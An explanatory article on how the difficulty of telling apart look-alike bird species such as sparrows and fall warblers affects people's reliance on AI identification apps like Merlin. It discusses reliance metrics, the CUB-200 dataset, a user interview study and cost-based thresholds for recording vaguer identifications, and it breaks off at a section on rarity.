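# How Task Difficulty Affects Reliance on AI Classifiers: The Case of Visually Similar Species

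## Background: identifying similar species with AI, and how reliance is measured

An AI classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of categories. A bird identification app, for example, names the species in a user's picture or recording. Some species look so much alike that people struggle to tell them apart, and computer scientists call distinguishing between such similar categories fine-grained classification. Users often trust an app's answer less when the bird belongs to one of these groups. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) quotes one user of the app Merlin who was "a little bit more skeptical" of its answers for female warblers and female sparrows.

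Whether that doubt is sensible depends on how likely the app is to be wrong about such a bird and how likely the user is to do better without it. People easily forget the second factor. A user can have good reason to think the app is less reliable on sparrows and still have no better answer.

### Easy birds and hard birds

The male Northern Cardinal is red all over with a black face, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) identification page *Northern cardinal* lists no species that resembles him. eBird, a public database of bird sightings run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, describes the species in *Northern Cardinal* as distinctive "even with a poor view" because of its crest, large red bill and long tail. The female is brownish, and USGS warns that she looks similar to the Pyrrhuloxia, which is greyer and has a curved yellow bill. The difficulty of identifying a species can therefore differ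 between males and females.

Sparrows have far fewer markings to identify them by. Devokaitis (2019), in *Learn How to ID These 5 Confusing Streaked Sparrows*, counts 43 species of the New World sparrow family common in the United States and Canada. Most birds with "sparrow" in their name are small and brown, and bold patterns are rare. The marks they do have are also unreliable. A Savannah Sparrow usually shows some yellow in front of the eye when seen closely, but its amount and richness vary greatly between birds, and Fox Sparrows come in five distinctive-looking forms. Audubon's *The Biggest Differences Between Song and Savannah Sparrows* mentions that birders' shorthand for sparrows is "little brown birds".

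Warblers, by contrast, are hard to identify because their plumage changes. In early summer a male Blackburnian Warbler has a bright orange throat and a Cape May Warbler is streaked with yellow. By fall most of the colour has gone, and Bangor Daily News (2025) describes these two, along with the Bay-breasted and Blackpoll, as turning into dark, streaky birds with white wing bars. Young birds are also hard to tell apart. The Cornell Lab's guide All About Birds gives a typical description of a juvenile, with a blurry, streaked breast and pale edges on the wing feathers, and notes that it fits many species.

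Sometimes a mark would identify the species, but the observer can't see it. Female and immature Yellow Warblers closely resemble female and immature Hooded and Wilson's Warblers. Of the three, only the Yellow Warbler has yellow spots in its tail, and it has them in every plumage. According to the lesson on the species at Bird Academy, the Cornell Lab's teaching site, these spots are sometimes hard to see.

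The tail spots show why we should distinguish two kinds of difficulty. Category difficulty is how often people misidentify a species even in a good photograph, because other species resemble it. Image difficulty is how hard a particular photograph is, whatever the species, because of blur, angle, light or distance. A cardinal half hidden at dusk is an easy category in a hard image, while a Lincoln's Sparrow in a sharp portrait is the reverse. But the two interact: a photograph taken from the front hides the tail, which doesn't matter for a male cardinal but may make a female Yellow Warbler impossible to identify. If an experiment compares "hard" pictures with "easy" ones without saying what made them hard, we can't tell which kind of difficulty people responded to.

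### How an identification app works

Merlin, the Cornell Lab's free app, identifies birds from photographs and sound. To build the photo feature, developers gather pictures already labelled by species, thousands per species according to eBird's help page for the feature. They run these through a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. When the output for a picture differs from its label, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the output closer to the label. Developers don't write rules about marks such as tail spots. The network learns whatever patterns separate the labelled pictures, and these may or may not be the marks in a field guide.

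When a user submits a photograph, the trained network detects birds in it, draws a box around each one, and gives each box a species and a score, according to eBird's account of how the same model checks photos that birders upload. For sound, the app first converts the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies occur at each moment, and then passes that picture to an image network, as Hoffman and Van Horn explain in *Behind the Scenes of Sound ID in Merlin*.

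The program can then use place and date to adjust the scores. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a photograph of a female cardinal scores 0.50 for Northern Cardinal, 0.40 for Pyrrhuloxia and 0.10 for everything else. If the user is in Ohio, where Pyrrhuloxias don't live, the program can remove that species and rescale the remaining scores, which raises the cardinal's to 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83. In southern Arizona, where both species live, the scores stay roughly the same. A more refined program would multiply each score by how often observers report that species in that place and week. Merlin's help page describes the simpler method, which filters the possible species by location and time of year. Users can turn the filter off by tapping "I Don't Know" on the location and date screen. The final output is a list of the species that best match.

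Knowing the place and date of a sighting helps a great deal when similar species live in different areas, but hardly at all when they migrate through the same area at the same time. The four drab warblers pass through Maine in the same weeks of fall, so place and date don't rule out any of them.

Networks also have trouble with some images for reasons that don't affect people in the same way. eBird gives the example of a snipe hidden in grass, where the model can miss the bird the photographer meant and name a more visible one instead. A person who had watched the snipe land would not make that mistake. Human difficulty and AI difficulty are therefore separate quantities. They are the error rates of people and of the classifier on the same species or image, and how closely they are correlated has to be measured.

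### Trust, confidence and reliance

Researchers who study how people use AI advice distinguish several concepts that people often treat as the same in everyday speech. One is trust, which John Lee and Katrina See defined in 2004, in work on automation, as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Kim and colleagues quote this definition, as do many others. Vulnerability means that a mistake would do some harm. For a birder the harm is usually small, perhaps a false record in a database or a wrong fact learned, but Kim and colleagues judged it enough for the word "trust" to apply.

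Confidence in an output is narrower than trust in the app. It is the probability a user gives to one answer being correct, and it can fall from one photograph to the next while trust stays the same. (Kim and colleagues use "confidence" a little differently, for the attitude a person has when nothing is at stake.) Reliance is the behaviour of adopting the AI's answer as one's own. Over-reliance means adopting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Calibrated reliance means following the AI when, and only when, it is more likely to be right than the available alternatives.

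Trust and reliance don't always go together. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who doesn't trust the bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. A birder who trusts an app can also overrule it on a warbler whose tail spots were clearly visible.

A survey rating and a switch to the AI's answer measure different things. The rating usually concerns the system as a whole. Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, had people rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. A switch concerns one case and depends on both the quality of the person's own answer and their opinion of the AI. A beginner who has no idea which sparrow they are looking at may accept the app's answer with little confidence in it. The two measures are still somewhat related. *Enhancing Understanding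 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, which means the ratings account for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed them.

### The judge-advisor design

To observe reliance directly, most experimenters use the judge-advisor design, a procedure from older research on human advice. The participant, as judge, looks at the case and answers alone. The participant then sees the AI's answer and gives a final answer, which may differ from the first.

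The first answer matters because a participant who agrees with an AI that a bird is a "Song Sparrow" may have followed the AI or may have known the bird already. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, make this their main criticism of studies that record only a final decision, since the decision might have been the same without the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether reliance was appropriate, and 20 of them used a design with two or more steps.

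Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for such data. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) uses only the cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right:

RAIR = (cases where the person switched to the correct AI answer) / (all cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) uses only the cases where the person started out right and the AI was wrong:

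RSR = (cases where the person kept the correct first answer) / (all cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong)

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1. A low RAIR means under-reliance, and a low RSR means over-reliance. Both are needed because a person who always adopts the AI's answer gets a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while a person who never changes their own answer gets a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

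Here is an invented participant who identifies ten birds.

| Bird in the photograph | First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Cardinal, male | Northern Cardinal | Northern Cardinal | Northern Cardinal | neither |
| Blue Jay | Blue Jay | Blue Jay | Blue Jay | neither |
| Yellow Warbler, female | Wilson's Warbler | Yellow Warbler | Yellow Warbler | RAIR (success) |
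| Cape May Warbler, fall | Blackpoll Warbler | Cape May Warbler | Cape May Warbler | RAIR (success) |
| Savannah Sparrow | Song Sparrow | Savannah Sparrow | Song Sparrow | RAIR (failure) |
| Lincoln's Sparrow | Song Sparrow | Lincoln's Sparrow | Song Sparrow | RAIR (failure) |
| Song Sparrow | Song Sparrow | Savannah Sparrow | Song Sparrow | RSR (success) |
| Fox Sparrow | Fox Sparrow | Song Sparrow | Fox Sparrow | RSR (success) |
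| Vesper Sparrow | Vesper Sparrow | Savannah Sparrow | Savannah Sparrow | RSR (failure) |
| Blackpoll Warbler, fall | Bay-breasted Warbler | Cape May Warbler | Bay-breasted Warbler | neither |

Four birds count toward RAIR, and the participant switched to the AI's answer on two of them, so RAIR = 2/4 = 0.50. Three count toward RSR, and the participant kept their initial answer on two, so RSR = 2/3 ≈ 0.67. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two cruder measures that are also in use. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's (here 5/10), and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer (here 3/8). Neither accounts for whether switching was a good idea.

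In the last row of the table, the participant and the AI were both wrong but chose different species, so neither RAIR nor RSR counts the case. This requires more than two possible answers, since otherwise two wrong answers would be the same. With dozens of species, it should happen most often for the hardest ones. Both measures therefore leave out some of the cases that matter most for look-alikes.

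They also rely on hindsight to score each decision. On the five sparrows, the participant rejected both of the AI's correct answers, for a RAIR of zero, which looks like stubbornness. Yet the participant's first answers were right on three of the five and the AI's on only two, so someone who could not tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones would have done better to ignore it on sparrows. Schemmer and colleagues make the general point that case-by-case judgement helps only when people can recognise some of the AI's errors. Otherwise, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the person and never follow it if it is less accurate. They also set a stricter standard for appropriate reliance than a good score on either measure. The person with the AI must outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. The invented participant finished with six birds right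 overall, up from five, but did not meet this standard because the AI alone also got six right.

In their experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. The researchers picked the reviews so that the advice was right exactly half the time. Without any explanation of the advice, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%. People mostly kept their first answers, which was reasonable because those answers were right 55.5% of the time, slightly more often than the advice. A second group also saw which words had driven the classifier's decision. Their RAIR was higher, at about 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Their average trust rating was almost the same as the first group's (4.40 against 4.45 on a seven-point scale), so the questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in reliance.

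### The CUB-200 photographs

Most reliance experiments that use bird pictures draw them from a single collection, CUB-200-2011 (CUB-200). Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) describe it in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They built it to test computer vision on fine-grained classification, and it holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, around 60 for most of them. The team searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each species and paid online workers to filter the results. Workers also marked 15 body parts in each picture and recorded 312 visible attributes, such as belly colour. These labels make the collection useful for experiments that explain a classifier's answer by pointing at a bill or a wing. Wah and colleagues note that some pairs of species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even for expert bird watchers.

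CUB-200 has flaws that matter for any study of difficulty. In *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) had experts check the whole collection, and the experts found 494 wrong labels, about 4% of the pictures. Roughly half of the mislabeled pictures showed a species that was not among the 200, so the answer key sometimes marks a participant wrong who is right. The experts also went back to the raw search results and found that the paid workers had discarded, on average, 11.6% of the correct pictures of each species, and had tended to discard the most difficult ones. CUB-200 therefore understates image difficulty but keeps much of the category difficulty, which is almost an advantage for studying look-alike species.

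CUB-200 labels birds only by species, so male and female cardinals share a category. Van Horn and colleagues' dataset, NABirds, splits species into "visual categories" by sex, age and plumage wherever these change a bird's appearance, dividing two species of hawk into six categories. An experimenter who sorts CUB-200 pictures into easy and hard by species name alone will put some drab females among the easy birds.

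Tests on these pictures may also overstate a classifier's accuracy. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some of the pictures also appear in ImageNet, the large image collection on which developers often pretrain their networks, so a network may already have seen some of its test images. But the annotations include no place or date, so laboratory participants and the classifier advising them have to work from the picture alone, while a birder in Ohio using Merlin can rule out Pyrrhuloxias by location.

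## Interviews with users of a bird identification app

Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 Merlin users over Zoom in July and August 2022, including the one who doubted the app's answers for female warblers and sparrows. The researchers wanted to study people who choose to use an AI in daily life, since most earlier work on trust had recruited online workers to try a system in an experiment. Merlin suited the study because its users range from complete beginners to ornithologists. The app had over a million downloads when they wrote the paper.

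### The participants and the questions

To find participants, the researchers posted a screening survey on a birding Discord server, a Slack group for AI and conservation, several Slack workspaces at their own institution, and Twitter, where they also wrote to accounts that had mentioned Merlin. From the people who responded, they picked a group that varied as much as possible in knowledge of birds and of AI:

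| | Low AI knowledge | Medium AI knowledge | High AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low bird knowledge | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium bird knowledge | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| High bird knowledge | 2 | 3 | 2 |

People in the top row knew nothing about birds or had recently started birding. Those in the middle row had been birding for a few years or could identify most local birds, and those in the bottom row had been birding longer or did bird-related work. Eleven of the 20 used Merlin several times a week, eight once a week and one once a month.

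Because this sample includes very different people, it is good for finding out what kinds of reasoning exist, but it is poor for estimating how common each kind is, since the researchers chose users to fill a grid instead of drawing them at random. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no new, former or non-users, so the sample would miss someone who had given up on Merlin after a run of bad sparrow identifications.

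The interviews lasted about an hour. The questions included how accurate participants thought Merlin was, how they knew whether it was right, and whether it worked better on "certain types of inputs or certain bird species". The last question could have suggested to participants that accuracy varies by species. But none of the questions about everyday use mentioned difficult birds, so participants seem to have connected difficulty with the app's reliability themselves. The interviewers then described two imaginary situations with higher stakes, a sick bird at the vet's and a game show with money at risk.

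To analyse the answers, the team read five transcripts, noted what stood out, and looked for a theory that fitted. They chose a 1995 model of trust within organisations by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. It separates the belief that someone is trustworthy from trust itself, and both from the actions that follow. The team used the model to write a codebook, a list of labels for kinds of statement, and applied it to all 20 interviews.

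*Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports what users in the same interviews wanted the app to explain, and gives more detail about the coding. One researcher applied the final codebook to all the transcripts for this analysis. The team did not calculate how often two coders would agree, arguing that such a figure doesn't suit interpretive research. This is defensible if the aim is to find themes, but it means that a statement such as "eight participants wanted this" is a rough count of who brought something up.

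### Two rules for judging an answer

Most of the 20 participants (P1 to P20) thought highly of Merlin and said it was right nine or ten times out of ten. The exceptions were P2, who said the sound feature often made mistakes, and P6, who was disappointed with the photo feature. The majority's estimate is close to what one of the developers said in 2016, that Merlin was right about 90% of the time for good photographs.

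An app can be accurate overall and still often misidentify certain species. If a quarter of all photographs show hard species, an app that is right on 99% of the easy photographs and 63% of the hard ones is right 90% of the time overall. A user can therefore reasonably trust the app in general but hesitate when it identifies a sparrow.

Kim and colleagues found that some participants had rules of thumb for deciding which answers to believe. One was to consider how likely the species is in the area. P6 would accept that a common or even an uncommon bird might be correct, but "if it's a super rare bird, then definitely not." Merlin makes this rule easy to apply. According to eBird, it puts a red dot beside species that are rare at the user's location and date, and an orange semicircle beside uncommon ones.

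P1 explained the other rule, which was to consider how hard the bird is to identify. P1 trusted the app more when the bird was "relatively unambiguous" and less when it might be a little brown bird, which for P1 included female warblers as well as sparrows. P1 called these "really hard to ID, even for a human ornithologist". The help page that explains the red and orange symbols lists no symbol for easily confused species, so users have to know which species those are.

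The two rules can disagree. A Song Sparrow in Ohio is likely but hard to identify, while a male Northern Cardinal in Alaska would be very unlikely but easy to identify. P6 needs the app's answer first, because the rule is about the species it names. P1 first recognises the bird as some sort of sparrow, and then has less confidence in whatever species the app offers. Because the difficulty rule lowers confidence equally in "Song Sparrow" and "Lincoln's Sparrow", it doesn't help a user decide between them.

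P1's examples concern category difficulty, since female warblers are hard to identify even in a good picture. Kim and colleagues also quote P1 on handling image difficulty by leaving out blurred or obstructed photographs, choosing ones that show the bird from the side, and sometimes raising the contrast or brightness before uploading. Such steps can often help with a bad photograph, but they can't make a female warbler more distinctive, and P1 was left in doubt about those birds.

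The paper doesn't establish how many of the 20 participants used the difficulty rule. Kim and colleagues cite six (P1, P2, P6, P16, P17 and P19) for rules of thumb in general, without saying who used which. They quote P6 on likelihood and P1 on difficulty, so between one and six of those cited applied the difficulty rule in everyday use. The true number could be higher, since people may follow a rule without mentioning it in an interview. When the researchers later write that "participants" trusted the app more on easy tasks, they are relying on this evidence and the sick-bird answers. We can conclude that some experienced users reason this way, and P1's remark is specific enough to show how.

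Birders aren't the only people who trust an AI more for some tasks than for others. *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people using an AI that answers questions about what a camera shows, found that they generally trusted it less for locating things than for other tasks. They were cautious about navigation and distances, especially under time pressure. Difficulty is hard to separate from danger in that study, because a wrong answer about a distance can hurt someone. P1's doubt is a clearer example of a response to difficulty, since misnaming a warbler hurts nobody.

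### What users did with an answer they doubted

P1 was sceptical, but did not fall back on their own guess. If a result seemed ambiguous, P1 said, "I would usually consult somebody", meaning friends or birders online. Measures such as RAIR and RSR leave out this third option of keeping the question open until someone better informed has looked.

Other participants checked the app's identifications in different ways. P10 compared field marks, such as bill shape, with the app's reference photographs. P20 played the reference recordings one after another until one matched. When the app identified a bird by sound, P10 and P18 tried to see it. P4 looked up local birders on eBird, found them on Facebook or LinkedIn, and messaged them.

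Some participants went further and disregarded any answer they couldn't confirm (Kim and colleagues cite P3, P4, P15 and P18). P15 and P18 both considered the app trustworthy, but P15 had never relied on it alone for a species they hadn't seen before, and P18 never added a bird to their personal records based on the sound feature alone.

The interviewees described how they use Merlin, but the researchers did not observe anyone using it. A person who describes careful checking to an interviewer may skip it on an ordinary walk. Apart from P1's remark about ambiguous results, we also can't tell from the interviews whether people check hard-to-identify birds more than easy ones. To find out, researchers would have to record what users do with both.

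### Why beginners could not apply the difficulty rule

Participants P11, P12 and P13 said they knew too little about birds to judge the app's accuracy. P11 said, "As far as I know, it's been perfect," but added that they wouldn't recognise a mistake. P12 assumed that an app with so many users must be fairly accurate. P13 said that if the app misidentified a bird they couldn't see, they would have no way of knowing.

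All three belonged to the group with the least knowledge of birds. None of the seven participants whom Kim and colleagues cite for checking answers or discarding unconfirmed ones were in that group. According to the table of participants, P11 and P13 were also in the group that knew most about AI. They use, study or work with AI in their daily lives and had detailed ideas about how Merlin's networks might operate, but this did not help them judge its answers. The pattern is only suggestive with so few participants, but it makes sense because knowing how a network learns doesn't tell you that a Savannah Sparrow looks like a Song Sparrow.

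The difficulty rule depends on this sort of knowledge, because a user must know which birds are hard to identify and recognise when they are looking at one. Comparing a photograph with the app's reference pictures doesn't strictly require expertise, as Kim and colleagues note, but it can easily mislead users when species look alike. Suppose the app wrongly names a Savannah Sparrow as a Song Sparrow. A beginner opens the Song Sparrow pictures, sees a small streaky brown bird, and is satisfied. The Savannah Sparrow pictures would satisfy them just as well, but they have no reason to open them because, unlike an experienced birder, they don't know which other species to rule out.

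The people who might benefit most from a warning about hard species are therefore the least able to warn themselves. They also can't easily learn from experience, because a mistake they don't notice doesn't change their opinion of the app.

*Evaluation of the e‐Surveyor Mobile Application for Undertaking Plant Surveys* describes a trial of a plant app in which a few participants corrected the AI's suggestion when they believed it was wrong, regardless of their ability at recording plants. Lack of expertise evidently doesn't stop everyone from overruling an AI, though people who are willing to overrule it can't necessarily tell when it is wrong.

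### The sick bird and the game show

In the first imaginary situation, the participant takes a sick bird to a vet who doesn't recognise the species, and the treatment depends on which species it is. Participants were asked whether they would recommend Merlin. They again mentioned difficulty, and three of the sceptical participants gave different reasons.

P4 reasoned that if neither they nor the vet knew the bird, it must look ambiguous, and Merlin probably wouldn't know it either. P15 thought that birds taken to a vet are often young, which makes them harder for people to identify and "presumably harder for Merlin" too. P6, who knew a lot about AI, thought Merlin's developers had presumably not trained it on sick birds, so P6 could imagine it "doing something crazy".

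P4 and P15 both infer that the app will struggle with a bird because people find it hard to identify, and P15 signals the inference with "presumably." P6 does not make this inference. A sick male cardinal, for example, might be easy for any birder to identify but look unlike the photographs the network was trained on. All three participants doubt the app on the same bird but disagree about why it might fail, which a researcher who recorded only their level of trust would miss.

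Other participants would have used the app. P17 would recommend it to get "into the right ballpark" and then check the result against other sources. P2 and P16 favoured it because it was familiar or easy. P15 appears in the study both as a sceptic and as someone who thought trying the app wouldn't hurt. These positions are compatible, since P15 also felt that Merlin would not confuse a baby hawk with a chickadee. An app may well get the kind of bird right but the species wrong, and for some treatments knowing the kind might be enough.

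Participants in the game show had to choose a single resource, which led them to make comparisons that questions about trust alone might not have prompted. P1 and P4 would use Merlin if time was short. Otherwise, P1 preferred a good field guide and P4 preferred asking people on Discord. P20 would use the app for a sound but might search online for a bird shown in a picture, because they believed they knew enough to guess its type. P20 was comparing what the app does best with what they could manage without it. Reliance depends on this comparison, so doubt about the app does not by itself determine whether someone will use it.

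### An assumption the interviews could not test

Kim and colleagues noticed that participants expected the Merlin app to struggle on the same tasks as people, an assumption called human projection. They warn that this may be a mistake, because research suggests that AI models recognise images differently from the human brain and make different errors. But they had no access to Merlin's models, and say they can't rule out that it does struggle on the same birds as people. We can't determine from interviews with users whether the assumption is right for this app.

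The interview study lists task difficulty among the factors that influence trust, and classes it as a feature of the context, separate from the features of the user and of the AI. This slightly obscures the fact that difficulty depends on who or what is identifying the bird. A female warbler that most birders can't identify might be easy for a network that can detect some small, consistent difference in its plumage.

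The participants may not have had much direct evidence of how the app performs on hard identifications. Kim and colleagues report that P1, P4 and P8 were particularly curious about how the AI deals with difficult cases, such as little brown birds and mockingbirds that imitate other species. If P1 had often seen the app fail on sparrows, they would have had less reason to wonder. It seems more likely that P1 inferred the app's weakness from the difficulty people have, though they may also have seen it fail sometimes.

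The interviewers showed participants three real Merlin results: a correct identification, a mistake that even experienced birders might make, and a mistake that people wouldn't make. In the second, the app mistook a Marsh Wren for a House Wren. The difficulty rule would have made a user wary of that mistake, but not of the third, in which the app named a Ruby-throated Hummingbird. The researchers chose these pictures to illustrate explanations, so the examples show that both kinds of error occur, but not how often.

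### The information users wanted

When they discussed using the app, all the participants wanted information that would help them work with it. Eight wanted the app to show how confident the AI was in its answer. P2 wanted a percentage, because without one "I just don't have a gauge of how correct it is". Six wanted to know more generally what the AI was good and bad at. P1 said this would show when identifications "may be more or less reliable", which users who follow the difficulty rule try to estimate without help from the app.

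A few users had already tested the app themselves. Four tried to fool it with sounds such as animal noises and bird impressions. P4 and P20 shortened recordings or removed the location to see how the answer changed.

BirdNET, a sound identification app, gives users a confidence score in words with each answer, as Wood, Kahl and colleagues (2022) describe in *The machine learning–powered BirdNET App reduces barriers to global bird research*. Merlin's sound feature names a bird only when the model is confident enough, so the user knows that an answer has passed some threshold but can't see by how much. Its lead developer, Grant Van Horn, told Nakano in *The Power of Suggestion Part II* that, for every species, at least 90% of the app's identifications should be correct (its precision), and it should identify at least 70% of the sounds that the species makes (its recall). Van Horn also mentioned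 songs that sound alike as a known weakness, especially when they begin the same way, because the app may identify the bird from the first couple of seconds.

P7 wanted the app to give a less specific answer when its confidence was low, such as naming the wren family when it couldn't identify the exact species. This may be the most useful request for look-alikes, because the app could identify the family with near certainty but be unable to distinguish between two species in it. Birders already record sightings this way. eBird advises them to enter a "slash", such as Short-billed/Long-billed Dowitcher, or a "spuh", such as "shorebird sp.", when they are uncertain. However, Merlin's model suggests only full species when it checks photographs uploaded to eBird.

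Participants also saw mock-ups of four kinds of explanation. One was a heatmap that coloured the important parts of the photograph. Another showed similar training photographs, a third listed features such as "long beak" with scores, and the last matched parts of the bird to parts of other photographs. Fourteen participants picked the last kind as a favourite. Many participants complained that the heatmaps were too coarse and just highlighted the whole bird. P19 noted that the heatmap for the misidentified Marsh Wren didn't highlight the white eyebrow, which House Wrens don't have.

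P19 also doubted that similar photographs would help beginners with difficult birds, where the differences are subtle, and thought the photographs might "open the door for user error". Both P19 and P20 worried about explanations that make a wrong answer convincing. P20 feared that people learning to identify birds would believe the mistake more readily and remember it. P19 thought that users might hold on to a wrong identification more firmly, and that if they submitted it as data, the app could learn from their mistake.

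## What difficulty should change in a user's decision

A user who doubts the app's answer about a sparrow can record that answer anyway, record their own, or leave the species unidentified. The best choice depends on how accurate the app and the user each are, and on how much harm a wrong record would do.

### One hundred photographs

Suppose a user has 100 photographs, 80 of distinctive birds and 20 of little brown birds. These invented figures give the share that the app, a novice and an expert would each identify correctly on their own:

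| | 80 distinctive birds | 20 little brown birds | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | 98% | 75% | 93.4% |
| Novice | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Expert | 99% | 90% | 97.2% |

The novice and the expert should both doubt the app more on the brown birds, where one answer in four is wrong, than on the distinctive birds, where one in fifty is wrong. Someone who knew only the app's overall accuracy of 93.4% would expect one or two mistakes among the 20 brown birds, but there would be five. The difficulty rule is therefore correct about confidence here, and both users should lower theirs by the same amount.

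The novice and the expert should act differently. On the brown birds, the novice alone gets 6 right and the app gets 15, so the novice should prefer the app's answer to a guess. A novice who fell back on their own judgement because they doubted the app would get about 84 photographs out of 100 right instead of 93. The app helps the novice most where it is least reliable, adding 45 percentage points to their accuracy on the brown birds and only 8 on the distinctive ones. The expert gets 18 of the brown birds right and should override the app.

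These percentages are averages, but a user decides about one photograph at a time. A novice who saw yellow spots in a warbler's tail before the bird flew off may have a much better than 30% chance of identifying it correctly.

### When the discount is an error

Now suppose a second app is right on 93.4% of both the distinctive birds and the brown ones. Its overall accuracy is the same as the first app's, so a user who knows only that figure can't tell them apart. A user who expects apps to make more mistakes on the birds that people find hard would discount both apps' answers on those birds equally.

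With the second app, this discount is a mistake. A novice who puts its accuracy on brown birds at 75% is too low by about 18 points. They should still follow the app, since even 75% beats their own 30%, but they will waste time checking correct answers. The mistake is worse for the expert, because the app's 93.4% accuracy on brown birds now beats the expert's 90%, while the expert still beats the app on distinctive ones. The expert should therefore rely on the app for the hard birds and overrule it on the easy ones, which is the reverse of the difficulty rule.

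We would have to measure a real classifier to know which of the two apps it resembles more. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2023) made a small comparison between a classifier's confidence and people's own ratings, using ten randomly chosen images from a public dataset. On two of the ten, the classifier had low confidence while people had medium to high confidence. People also differed from one another on almost every image, so an image that is "hard for humans" may not be hard for a particular user.

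### When to record only "sparrow species"

So far the user has had to name a species. Birders can also record just "sparrow species", which is almost always true but less useful. To decide when this is best, give each outcome a cost. A correct species costs nothing, a wrong species costs *w*, and a vague record costs *v*, which is smaller than *w*. If the species on offer has probability *p* of being correct, then:

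expected cost of naming the species = (1 − *p*) × *w*

expected cost of the vague record = *v*

Naming the species is better when (1 − *p*) × *w* is less than *v*, which rearranges to:

*p* > 1 − *v*/*w*

This is a version of Chow's rule, a 1970 rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example that treats a refusal as 0.2 times as bad as an error, so the classifier should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 80%. It also points out that the exact probability doesn't matter once it is clearly over the threshold. A birder likewise only needs to know whether an answer's probability is above or below the threshold.

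Suppose one wrong record does as much harm as five vague ones, so that *v*/*w* is 0.2 and the threshold is 80%. If each wrong record counts as 1, the total harm over the 20 brown birds would be 14 from the novice's own guesses, 5 from the app's answers and 4 from vague records. The novice should therefore write "sparrow species". The expert's own answers would do a total harm of only 2, so the expert should go on naming species. Doubt about the app now changes what the novice should do, even though it gave them no reason to prefer their own guess. The discount can also lead the novice to a worse choice. If the app is right on 93.4% of brown birds, using its answers would do a total harm of about 1.3, but a novice who wrongly put its accuracy at 75% would choose vague records, which would do a harm of 4.

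The threshold depends on what the record is for. In a private list, a wrong name may do little harm and a vague entry may be nearly worthless. If *v*/*w* is 0.6, the threshold falls to 40% and the novice should record the species the app suggests. For a scientific database, where one wrong record might be as bad as twenty vague ones, the threshold is 95%, and even the expert should often record only "sparrow".

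*To Each Metric Its Decoding* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2025) works out such thresholds for whole trees of categories, such as species within families. Answers are often scored by counting the steps in the tree between the answer and the truth. If the bird is a Song Sparrow, "sparrow" is one step away and "Lincoln's Sparrow" is two, up to the group and down again. Naming only the group is then penalized half as much as naming the wrong species in it, and the best answer is the most specific category with a probability above 50%. Plaud and colleagues found that the choice of decision rule matters more when the input leaves more doubt about the answer, which they illustrate with increasingly blurred photographs.

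An app could apply a threshold itself. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) describes a method that starts from the most likely specific category and moves up the tree until it reaches a group whose probability meets the threshold. If an app gave Song Sparrow 0.40, Lincoln's Sparrow 0.35 and Savannah Sparrow 0.20, it would add these up and report "sparrow" at 0.95. One classifier tested in the paper was wrong on 13% of images when it always gave the specific category. With a threshold of 0.77, its error rate fell to 4%, and its answers kept about 80% of their detail by the paper's measure. P7 asked for this feature in the interviews.

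The group can also be wrong. Let *g* be the probability that the bird is a sparrow, and suppose that naming the wrong group is as bad as naming the wrong species. The probability of the species given that the bird is a sparrow is then *p*/*g*, and the user should name the species when this exceeds 1 − *v*/*w*. If *p* is 0.75 and *g* is 0.95, *p*/*g* is about 79%, just under the 80% threshold, so the user should name only the group.

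This calculation needs accurate probabilities at both levels, and an accurate score for the species doesn't guarantee them. Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* that errors at different branches of a category tree can cancel out, so that the total looks right while the parts are wrong. Suppose an app gives a 95% chance that the bird is a sparrow and a 79% chance that a sparrow in this photo is a Song Sparrow, but the true figures are reversed. Either way, multiplying them gives a 75% chance of a Song Sparrow. The user would choose "sparrow species" as the safe option, and it would be wrong about one time in five.

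Some photographs don't contain enough information for anyone to name the species. In *RealBirdID*, Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,253 pictures from the nature-recording site iNaturalist that volunteers could identify only to genus (a group of closely related species), often because the song was needed or the view was obstructed. Low confidence in AI models' answers separated these pictures from identifiable ones only about as well as chance, so a confidence threshold would have done little to help a user reject those answers. The models dated from 2025 or earlier. Most were general-purpose, though a few were specialised for wildlife or biology, and the possible answers included thousands of species worldwide, so an app built for local birds may do better.

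### Rarity, and counting it twice

P6, an interview participant, had a rule of disbelieving the app when it named a very rare bird. Bayes' rule shows how much to doubt such an identification. It multiplies the odds of that species before seeing the picture by the strength of the evidence in the picture.

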